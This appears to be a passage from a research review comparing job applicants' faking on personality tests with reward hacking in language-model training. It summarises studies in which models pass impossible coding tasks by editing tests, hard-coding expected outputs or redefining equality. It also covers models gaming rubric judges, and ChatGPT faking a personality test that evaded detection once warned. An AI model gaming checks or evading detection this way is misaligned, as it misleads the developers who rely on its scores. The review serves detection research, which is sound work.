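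The applicants also took tests of job knowledge and verbal ability. All scores in the table have an overall mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The questionnaire score leaves out the bogus items.

| Bogus items claimed | Applicants | Questionnaire score | Job knowledge | Verbal ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,212 | 98.9 | 100.9 | 101.1 |
| One | 2,830 | 102.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Two | 1,217 | 105.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
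| Three | 109 | 108.2 | 89.4 | 83.6 |

The more invented experience people claimed, the better they scored on the questionnaire and the worse they scored on the tests. More able applicants may have less need to lie because they expect to do well anyway. They may also suspect a trap, in which case bogus items catch mainly clumsy fakers. People who claimed to have used the form, the riskiest of the three lies, had an average verbal score of 88.9, compared with 94.7 for the technique and 96.6 for the approach. Poor readers may also have misunderstood the questions, which would produce a similar pattern without any lying.

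Job knowledge correlated 0.17 with the questionnaire score among applicants who claimed none of the bogus items and 0.40 among those who claimed all three. For verbal ability, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Levashina and colleagues take this as evidence that ability helps people who fake to fake effectively, which is what "do it well" in the title refers to.

The evidence is good only for job knowledge. Verbal scores varied more than twice as much among people who claimed all three bogus items as among those who claimed none, and a wider spread by itself raises a correlation. Ten extra points of verbal ability went with 2.2 extra points on the questionnaire among people who claimed none of the items and 2.1 among those who claimed all three. For job knowledge, the figures were 1.8 and 3.0. The study's regression analysis also found a significant effect of this kind for job knowledge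 but not for verbal ability.

### Overclaiming questionnaires

Three bogus items provide little information about any one applicant, but an overclaiming questionnaire uses more. It lists topics under a heading such as historical events, and respondents rate how well they know each one (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019, *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*). Most topics are real, like the eruption of Vesuvius, but a few are invented, like the "Troisdorf catastrophe".

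The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In its standard form,

$$\text{accuracy} = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad \text{overclaiming} = \frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $H$ is the share of real topics that a person claims to know and $F$ is the share of invented ones. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

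Suppose one applicant claims to know 80% of the real topics and 20% of the invented ones. Their accuracy score is 1.68 and their overclaiming score is 0. Another applicant claims to know 95% of the real topics and 50% of the invented ones. Their accuracy score is 1.64 and their overclaiming score is 0.82. The two are about equally good at telling real topics from invented ones, but the second claims to know much more.

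Earlier studies had mixed results on whether overclaiming indicates faking. Dunlop and colleagues noticed that a study with clear results had used academic topics for a mock university application. One with weak results had used academic topics for a mock retail job, where such knowledge was unlikely to impress an employer. They therefore had 252 adults fill in two questionnaires, once honestly and once as if applying to be an accounts clerk. Overclaiming rose by a *d* of 0.75 on topics relevant to the job and by 0.43 on irrelevant ones.

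People who overclaimed more on the relevant topics also tended to inflate their personality scores more (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for irrelevant topics). Overclaiming by people who had been answering honestly was unrelated to score inflation (−0.02), so overclaiming seems to indicate faking only when there is something to gain. The correlation of 0.39 accounts for just 15% of the variation in score inflation, which is too little to justify accusing an individual of faking.

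Results from real hiring were weaker. Among 519 applicants for firefighter jobs in Western Australia, overclaiming about firefighting correlated at 0.10 to 0.25 with other possible signs of faking, such as extreme answers and self-promotion in the interview. Each of those signs is itself doubtful evidence of faking.

### Fast answers and edited answers

Computerized tests can also record how long each answer takes. Some studies found that fakers answer faster than honest people, while others found the opposite. Recent work suggests that both can be true, because people fake in different ways.

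Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser (2025), in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, sorted applicants by strategy. Some answer honestly, others edit their honest answers to make them more desirable, and a few ignore their own personality and give whatever answer looks best. The researchers had other people rate how desirable every answer option would look for the job, then used a statistical model to estimate whether each applicant's answers followed personality, desirability or both.

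| Applying for | Applicants | Honest | Edited | Purely faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank apprenticeship | 3,046 | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| Police traineeship | 1,824 | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Insurance agent | 2,007 | 27% | 57% | 16% |

As a check, Seitz and colleagues applied the model to 306 people who had answered the same items for career counseling, where faking would defeat the purpose. The model classified 81% of them as honest and fewer than 1% as pure fakers. In all three groups of applicants, people with higher intelligence scores were more likely to be honest and less likely to be pure fakers, which agrees with the results from bogus items.

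In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) reanalyzed the police applicants' data, this time classifying each answer separately and also using response times. About 26% of the answers were purely faked, although the earlier analysis had classified only 9% of the applicants as pure fakers. Most people who faked switched between editing and pure faking from one item to the next.

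The median time was 5.9 seconds for honest answers, 6.5 for edited ones and 4.7 for purely faked ones. Pure fakers skip consulting their own personality, while editors add a step. The model includes the assumption that editing takes longer than answering honestly, so that difference is not a finding. It includes no assumption about whether pure faking is faster or slower than answering honestly.

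So an employer will miss the edited answers by flagging only fast ones, or the pure fakes by flagging only slow ones. The times also overlap a great deal. In simulated data based on the police sample, the full model classified 63.3% of answers correctly, compared with 58.5% without response times. Always guessing "honest" would have been right about half the time. Seitz and Ulitzsch therefore advise looking at general trends for a person or an item and treating the classification of any single answer with caution.

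### Tasks that models can't pass honestly

For language models, the closest counterpart of a bogus item is a task that no model can pass without breaking the rules. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by taking two existing collections of programming tasks and changing the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, a function has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The models could see and edit the tests, but were told to put the written description first and leave the tests alone, so any model that passes has disobeyed.

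When a single expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short, self-contained problems. When the tests for the software projects contradicted each other, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each passed about half of the tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. More able job applicants, by contrast, fell for bogus items less often. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

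Cheating also depended on whether the models had an honest alternative. An applicant can always say they have never used the Wentzel Technique. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A trap without such an option may partly measure how a model handles an impossible task.

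Impossible tasks are also useful for testing detectors, because any pass must involve cheating. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways to detect reward hacking on 154 hard programming problems, most of which have honest solutions. One method was to run hidden tests, which a program that had only memorized the visible answers should fail. Of the programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were reward hacks, three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some other shortcuts passed all the hidden tests. A check for edited or deleted test files mostly flagged cases where Gemini was cleaning up files after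 it had already solved the problem.

Language models that read the finished program did better. On the clear-cut problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The 308 programs included only 12 known hacks, too few to rank the best judges. The researchers only spot-checked programs that no detector had flagged, so the number of hacks that every detector missed is unknown.

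### Decoy criteria

Both benchmarks test finished coding agents. In rubric-based training, the policy doesn't see the rubric, so it can't respond to a trap there with a false claim. But a developer could use a trap in the rubric to test the judge. This decoy criterion would require something no answer could contain, such as a figure from a study that doesn't exist, so the judge would be wrong whenever it marked the criterion as met. Giving decoys a weight of zero would keep them from affecting the training score. This proposal is based on an analogy with bogus items and hasn't been tested.

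The overclaiming formulas would then apply to the judge. Suppose that early in training it credits 40% of the real criteria and 5% of the decoys, which gives an accuracy of 1.39. Later it credits 70% of the real criteria. If it still credits 5% of the decoys, accuracy has risen to 2.17, and the answers have probably improved. If it now credits 25% of the decoys, accuracy has fallen to 1.20, so the policy may have found a style that makes the judge more likely to credit any criterion, real or decoy.

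Dunlop and colleagues' results suggest that decoys should be close to the topic of the prompt, as does Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that judges mostly give false credit for near misses. A judge that accepts "A and B" when the answer contains only A would probably reject a decoy about an imaginary battle when grading an answer about electricity bills, but it might accept "Names the water heater as the biggest consumer and gives its Wentzel rating". Decoys would not reveal that a judge accepts invented facts when checking real criteria, or that a rubric leaves out something important.

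### Reasoning effort

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The length of this reasoning might seem to be the natural counterpart of response time, but a model that has taken a shortcut can still write a long and plausible justification. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure instead how early in the reasoning the model could already have earned its reward. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and scores the answers with the same checker used in training. The result is the area under the curve:

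$$\text{TRACE score} = \int_0^1 \bar{R}(p)\,dp$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of the reasoning that the model has kept, and $\bar{R}(p)$ is the average reward for answers it is forced to give at that point. Suppose an honest model earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.28. A model that has found the answer hidden in the question might earn 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.85. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average before training, which assumes that the model wasn't hacking then.

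The team tested this on small models trained with planted loopholes. In one set of math problems, the correct answer was disguised as the problem's ID number. On a combined measure of precision and recall, TRACE scored close to the maximum of 1, while a much larger model that read the reasoning leveled off near 0.7. In a coding version, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in hacking and honest models, so it didn't help distinguish them.

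Another loophole was that any negative number counted as correct. The model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer, much as some applicants edit an honest response. The reasoning looked normal, but TRACE detected the exploit because the model also gave negative answers when forced to answer early.

These experiments used automatic checkers, and it is uncertain whether TRACE would work with a rubric and a judge. A policy can write decent advice on saving electricity with hardly any reasoning, so an early reward could just mean that the question was easy. TRACE also needs some reasoning to cut short, and in one coding experiment the smallest model stopped reasoning altogether once it had learned the exploit.

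### Signals from rubric-based training runs

Two other signals have been tried in rubric-based training itself. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted a sign that a policy had stopped improving which didn't require paying three leading models to grade its answers. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

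$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

For each answer, $\ell$ is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). If $\ell$ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, so seeing the rubric makes each token about 35% more probable on average. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

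Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that climb and then level off will correlate strongly, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak judge, the training score gave no reason to stop, but the gap peaked in mid-training, as the reference score did. In every run, the two peaks were within 100 steps of each other. That is precise enough to warn a developer, but not to pick the best step in a run of about 450. Each setup had only one run, though the pattern also appeared with the two larger policies.

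The gap can't show that a rubric is bad. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, yet this was the run in which the panel, which judged without the rubric, mostly preferred the original model's answers. The policy had learned to write what the rubric rewarded, which is all the gap measures.

Training logs provide the other signal. The coaching rumor at the US retailer showed up as a growing number of extreme answers over many months, which no single questionnaire could have revealed. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in the judge in their CHERRL experiments, built a language-model agent to detect trends like this. It reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores from each step, but has no access to the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, counts how often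 the suspicious feature occurs, and narrows down the step at which the feature started to become much more common.

The table compares its best version with a general coding agent and with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning one step at a time. The coding agent, Claude Code running on a Qwen model, was the most accurate of the four general agents tested.

| Bias and dataset | Actual onset (step) | CHERRL's detector | General coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
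|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed |
| Lexical, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Total error | | 120 steps | 198 steps | 217 steps in three runs |

CHERRL's detector was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format bias, which spread so slowly that its onset is hard to identify. Giving the step-by-step monitor the training scores as well didn't help, as it still missed three runs. Comparing answers over time seems to matter more than having the scores.

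All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a run without it. Each run also had a single, deliberately crude bias. The half-met criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found would probably be harder to spot in a log, because the kinds of error barely changed during training and the answers had no single feature, such as self-praise, that a detector could count. The detector also can't register a change until some hacked answers have appeared, but a developer who has saved earlier versions of the policy can go back to one from before the hacking began.

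## Forced-choice formats

On a rating scale, an applicant can claim to be well organized, warm, calm and inventive. Forced-choice tests make applicants choose between statements of similar appeal, so they can't endorse them all.

### Choosing and scoring

An item might ask which of these statements describes the applicant better:

- I am always prepared.
- I make people feel at ease.

A forced-choice item might ask applicants which describes them better, being prepared, which counts toward conscientiousness, or putting people at ease, which counts toward agreeableness. Test developers typically have people rate how desirable many such statements are, then group statements with nearly equal ratings. If both options look equally good, an applicant who wants to impress has no reason to prefer either and may as well answer honestly. Other tests present three or four statements at a time and ask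 applicants to rank them or to mark the ones that are "most like me" and "least like me".

The simplest scoring gives one point to the trait behind each chosen statement, so on a test with 30 pairs, everyone's points add up to 30. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total "ipsative". An applicant can't gain three points for conscientiousness without losing three elsewhere. But the scores show which traits are strongest within a person, so the employer can't properly use them to compare applicants. If the test covers five traits, someone high on all of them and someone low on all of them could both get 6 points for each.

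Martínez and Salgado distinguish two alternatives. Quasi-ipsative tests have no fixed total, for example because some statements don't count toward any trait, so a higher score on one trait needn't lower another. In normative tests, all the options in an item describe the same trait. (Other researchers call any scores normative if they allow comparisons between people.)

A statistical model can also recover comparable scores from choices between different traits. The usual one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, sets it out. Every statement has a utility for each person, which reflects how well it describes them:

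$$t = \mu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's level of the trait, $\lambda$ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, $\mu$ is the statement's general appeal, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The person picks the statement with the highest utility. For a pair of statements, A and B, it follows that

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu_A + \lambda_A\eta_A) - (\mu_B + \lambda_B\eta_B)}{\sqrt{\psi_A^2 + \psi_B^2}}\right)$$

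where $\psi$ is the standard deviation of the error, and $\Phi$ turns a position on a bell curve into a probability.

Suppose the two example statements have the same general appeal, but "I am always prepared" reflects its trait more strongly ($\lambda$ = 0.9) than "I make people feel at ease" does ($\lambda$ = 0.5). If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, a person one standard deviation above average on both traits chooses "prepared" 66% of the time, while a person one standard deviation below average on both chooses it 34% of the time. Over many pairs of statements, such differences in choice rates separate the two people, though simple point-counting might not. If both statements reflected their traits equally strongly, each person would choose "prepared" half the time, and their choices would provide no information about their overall level.

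### Conflicting meta-analyses

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) gives the most favorable estimate. It compared forced-choice scores between low-stakes and high-stakes settings and found that scores rose by a *d* of only 0.06 overall when the stakes were high. Scores rose less on tests whose developers had balanced the statements for desirability.

An overall average can hide faking on a purely ipsative test, because every gain on one trait is a loss on another, so the average change over all traits will be close to zero however much people fake. Martínez and Salgado object more specifically that one study of a test called TAPAS supplied over 120,000 of the participants and so largely determined the result. The study's supposedly honest group took the test alongside real selection tests, without being told that it was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress,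 a small difference between them is no evidence that the format works.

Martínez and Salgado conclude from a meta-analysis of 82 samples that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking best. In their summary, they highlight that faking inflated conscientiousness scores by 0.49 on quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 on ipsative ones, after correction for measurement error. But those figures come only from studies in which the same volunteers answered honestly and then faked. In their other comparisons, scores were inflated more on quasi-ipsative tests than on ipsative ones.

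| Inflation in conscientiousness | Ipsative tests | Quasi-ipsative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same volunteers, honest and told to fake | 1.27 (366 people) | 0.49 (3,332) |
| Separate groups of volunteers | 0.20 (588) | 0.64 (5,214) |
| Real applicants | 0.15 (912) | 0.43 (93,840) |

The figure of 1.27 comes from just 366 people. In the same studies, agreeableness fell by 0.63, which suggests that the volunteers gave up points on agreeableness to look more conscientious. The estimate for applicants on quasi-ipsative tests covers 93,840 people, but one or two huge samples probably supply most of them, since the corresponding estimate for emotional stability covers only 1,598.

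Martínez and Salgado also compare forced-choice results with earlier ones from rating scales. Among real applicants, before any correction, emotional stability scores rose by 0.05 on quasi-ipsative tests and by 0.34 on rating scales. Conscientiousness scores rose by 0.35 and 0.37, so the quasi-ipsative format hardly protected one of the traits that applicants inflate most. However, the two sets of studies used different samples, jobs and questionnaires.

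*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by including only studies that used matched versions of a test in both formats. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 and ratings by 0.75, or by 0.61 and 0.99 for traits that were desirable in the setting. The two formats predicted outcomes such as job performance about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking. This is the fairest of the comparisons, and it suggests that forced choice removes a bit less than half of the inflation.

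A smaller average rise in scores doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking. Frick found only two studies that had checked how faking changes individuals' ranks. One of them, by Heggestad and colleagues, found about as much faking with forced choice as with rating scales.

### When fakers agree on the best answer

How desirable a statement seems depends on the job. In a study that Frick cites, people claimed to be more agreeable when they applied to be a nurse than when they applied to be a manager. A would-be nurse would probably choose "I make people feel at ease" over "I am always prepared", even if people in general rate the two statements as equally desirable. Cao and Drasgow likewise found more inflation on traits highly relevant to the job.

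Frick's Faking Mixture model measures how well a set of statements resists this. It treats each response as either honest or faked:

$$P(r) = F\,P(r \mid \text{faked}) + (1-F)\,P(r \mid \text{honest})$$

Here $r$ is one way of ranking the statements, and $F$ is the probability that the person fakes this set. Three statements allow six rankings. If the statements are well matched, fakers disagree about which ranking is best, and about a sixth of them choose each one. The model measures agreement as the sum of squared differences between each ranking's share of fakers and one sixth. This sum is 0 if fakers choose all six rankings equally often and 0.83 if they all choose the same one. $F$ increases with the agreement on a set and with the person's inclination to fake.

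Frick applied the model to data from 1,244 people who had ranked the statements in 20 sets of three, once honestly and once as if applying for a master's program in psychology. The instructions for the second round listed the traits the university wanted. About half the people got a version in which the developers had matched the statements within every set on desirability. In the other version, seven of the sets had one statement replaced with a highly desirable one. All seven became easier to fake, as expected.

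Volunteers could still fake the matched sets. In one, most fakers ranked "I like to talk to strangers" first. In another, they avoided ranking "I am often sad" first, which left four plausible rankings out of six. Agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. By the model's estimates, a typical volunteer would have about an 83% chance of faking the best-matched set and about a 98% chance of faking the worst-matched. These figures probably overstate how often faking would occur among real applicants, who get no list of wanted traits. The developers had also matched the statements on general desirability, as rated by 33 students, not on their appeal to this program.

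### Language models as test takers

An applicant can now paste the questions into a chatbot. Phillips and Robie tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper in *Can a computer outfake a human?* Most of the models did at least as well as human fakers on a test that people find easy to fake. Most had more trouble with a test that people find hard to fake. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, reports that forced choice was generally harder for both people and models to fake, particularly when the options were full phrases. The models also struggled with less familiar traits such as integrity.

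Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may do much better. In a later study, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (2025), ChatGPT did not consistently beat people, according to Hogrefe. But once the researchers warned it about the detection methods, it overclaimed much less and no longer stood out from human fakers. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) found that applicants' self-reported use of generative AI rose between 2024 and 2025, and that using it was not systematically related to their predicted fit for the job.

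*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) compared forced choice with ratings on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities. It answered 60 statements, once as separate ratings and once as 30 matched pairs, under instructions either to be honest or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly improved the profile in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models gave ratings, but in only 4 when they answered in pairs.

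Scores from the pairs matched the assigned personalities somewhat less closely than scores from the ratings did, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because the pairs produced half as many responses. The experiment's conditions also favored forced choice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the nine test takers, had supplied the desirability ratings used for matching, and the instructions mentioned no job that would make one trait more useful than another.

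These models faked because a prompt told them to, and they had to guess which option would look better. A model in training doesn't have to guess, because if choosing "I am always prepared" regularly earned a higher score, reinforcement learning would make that choice more likely, however closely the developers had matched the two options for desirability. This inference from how training works suggests that matching on desirability would protect much less against a model trained on the scores than against one prompted to fake.

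### Comparing two answers

Some developers have the judge pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. This resembles forced choice, but it constrains the judge, not the model writing the answers. The model can still put every fact, disclaimer and heading into both answers, just as an applicant can agree with every statement on a rating scale.

Having a judge compare answers may even make gaming easier. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of answers for which they knew the judge's preference. They told a language model to make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual content. The judge then switched its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately.

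A second experiment suggests why. Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs. When they compared the two directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though they were allowed to. In the rest, style was the main difference on which they could base a choice. The researchers also took answers that broke one or two of the instructions and made them sound more assertive. This made direct comparisons much less accurate, while separate scores stayed reliable.

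This could matter a lot in GRPO training. Suppose a group contains four equally good answers, one of them unusually assertive. If the judge scores each answer separately and gives them all the same score, no answer has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge compares the answers and always prefers the assertive one, that answer wins all its comparisons, while the others win a third of theirs on average. Its advantage is then +1.73, and theirs is −0.58, so the policy is pushed strongly toward assertiveness even though the answers were equally good. This effect on training is an inference, since Tripathi and colleagues edited finished answers and did not train a policy. Their judges were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and stronger judges may be less affected by features like assertiveness.

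Identical scores can also hide real differences between answers. *RRC* (2026) reports that a judge trained to give single scores was nearly certain in its verdicts and hardly distinguished between answers of similar quality. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges assessed descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings, and both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 and 9 that half of the pairs it had to tell apart were tied. These results concern accuracy on answers that nobody had optimized against the judge, so they don't contradict the finding that judges are easier to distract when they compare answers.

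Comparing answers also requires more judgments than scoring each one separately. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that compares every answer with every other one in both orders and averages the results. For 16 answers, that takes 240 judgments instead of 16. Comparing each answer with only one reference answer from the group cuts the number to 30.

### Making credit cost something

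A closer counterpart of forced choice would require the policy itself to give something up. An ordinary rubric rarely requires this because, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, most of its points reward including something. A limit on length or on the number of claims would make the policy choose what to include.

Suppose a policy has written decent tips on saving electricity and can still add to them. It could explain in three sentences what the water heater costs to run, which it often gets wrong, or it could add three stock reminders, such as checking the bill.

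| Possible addition | Sentences | Points available | Chance of credit | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost of the water heater | 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.50 |
| Three stock reminders | 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.85 |

Without a length limit, the policy scores best by adding everything. If it has room for only three more sentences, it has to choose between credit for the reminders and credit for the running cost, as in a forced-choice test. But the options are badly matched, so training favors the reminders and the answer leaves out the running cost, the most useful part. The running cost would have to be worth 5.7 points for the two to be equally attractive. That number would change as the policy got better at working out the cost, so the developer would have to keep rematching the options.

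Penalties for false claims create a different trade-off. If a claim earns $w$ points when it is true and costs $c$ points when it is false, adding it pays only if its chance of being true is greater than

$$\frac{c}{w+c}$$

With no penalty, any claim with some chance of being true is worth adding. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, the policy should leave out anything less than 75% likely to be true. A claim with a 50% chance of being true would lose 1 point on average. These figures assume the judge catches every false claim. If it caught only 30% of them and credited the rest, the same claim would gain 0.4 points on average, and the penalty would no longer discourage it.

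### Trials of limits and grouped criteria

Developers have mostly tried limits on length. Without a limit, answers can keep growing without becoming more correct, as they did in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026). *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a more unusual trade-off, in which a model loses points if it writes a longer answer without also reasoning for longer.

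In *How2Everything* (2026), models learned to write step-by-step instructions, with a bonus for staying close to the length of a reference answer. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6 on the project's benchmark with the bonus. Without it, the model scored 67.0, but its answers were 53% longer than the reference. The researchers attribute the higher score to padding and consider the bonus necessary, though the scores alone don't rule out that some of the extra text was useful. Length limits can also do harm if they apply to the wrong text. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on long reasoning cut its length by more than half, but the model's benchmark score fell from 24.6 to 20.9.

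*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the best test of whether limiting length is enough. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with the usual weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half.

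| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

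Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, which fits the electricity example. A policy that has to cut something keeps whatever earns points most cheaply. Changing how the criteria combined was more effective. In an all-or-nothing group, the policy earns the group's points only if it meets every criterion in it:

$$s_{\text{group}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

where each $q$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. If the running cost and the three reminders formed a group, the reminders would earn nothing without the running cost. A failure clause adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

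Grouping still lets the policy satisfy every criterion, so it is not forced choice, but it addresses the same problem. In rating scales and ordinary rubrics, easy points can make up for missing hard ones. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, mentioning an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With the criteria grouped, the extra mention no longer raised the reward.

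Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline in quality to what rubrics leave out. These results suggest that adding up points is also part of the cause, because grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall score from the judge worked just as well, so strict all-or-nothing credit may not be essential. None of the rubric rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Even with the rewritten groups, the policy's answers were about three times as long after training as before, probably because points from different groups still add up.

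*LongTraceRL* (2026) goes further and makes all rubric credit depend on a correct final answer. Its rubric rewards finding the right people, places and other entities while answering questions about long documents. When the researchers gave rubric credit to wrong answers too, the total reward rose because the policy could collect points by listing likely entities from the documents, but the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. Requiring a correct answer stops the policy from collecting these points without answering correctly, but it also requires a final answer that a program can check, and many of the tasks for which developers write rubrics don't have one.

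## Follow-up questions and demands for evidence

Levashina and Campion found in a 2007 study that applicants faked more when interviewers asked follow-up questions for more detail. This contradicts the conventional view that such questions discourage faking because a made-up story should be harder to keep up under questioning.

### More questions, more faking

The 151 students in Levashina and Campion's mock interviews were taking a career course that required an interview for a grade. The six interviewers were graduate students with a background in human resources who didn't know the hypotheses. In each interview, ten of the 14 questions were either all about past behavior or all hypothetical. For example, some students described a time when they had a good idea and others opposed it, while the rest explained what they would do if that happened. In about half the interviews, the interviewer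 followed every answer with at least one stock probe, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" In the rest, interviewers could not prompt at all. Afterwards, the students filled in the anonymous questionnaire on faking tactics, which used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average extent of faking | No follow-up questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about past behavior | 1.41 | 1.83 |
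| Hypothetical questions | 1.65 | 1.98 |
| All interviews | 1.52 | 1.91 |

The overall difference is a *d* of about 0.67. Follow-up questions increased every type of faking, including the type closest to lying, which rose from 1.22 to 1.52. Asking about past behavior reduced exaggeration and ingratiation but did not significantly affect lying.

In informal conversations afterwards, students said they had taken the follow-up questions as a cue about which kinds of answer mattered, not as a check on their answers. Campion offers the same explanation in Purdue University's *Purdue study may help employers uncover truth in job interviews* (2008), saying that candidates learn from probing what the interviewer is interested in and then exaggerate or conceal to match.

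That explanation can't be complete, because a probe followed every question, so students couldn't tell from the probes which questions mattered most. They may have inferred that their first answer was too thin. They also talked for longer, which gave them more opportunities to exaggerate. And if being questioned made them more aware of what they had exaggerated, their ratings of their own faking would rise even if they hadn't faked more. The students also had only a grade at stake, and the stock probes never confronted anyone with a contradiction.

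Hagemeister and Venz (2009), in *Do people when probed in employment interviews really fake more?*, repeated the comparison with 30 students and graduates in Germany in mock interviews for a trainee position. Their probes were more specific, such as "What was the result?", and the interviewer asked them only if the candidate hadn't already covered the point. Candidates who got follow-up questions again tended to report more faking, though the sample is too small to establish much.

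Afterwards, the researchers asked the candidates why they had or hadn't faked, then sorted their explanations, which was the more useful part of the study.

| Explanation | Mentions | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question set off faking | 70 | 24 |
| A follow-up question was a reason to continue faking | 57 | 19 |
| Without follow-up questions, there was less faking | 18 | 12 |
| A follow-up question brought out something the candidate had left out | 22 | 16 |
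| Expecting follow-up questions was a reason not to fake | 18 | 13 |
| Expecting none was a reason to fake | 15 | 11 |
| Other ways in which follow-up questions favored the truth | 14 | |

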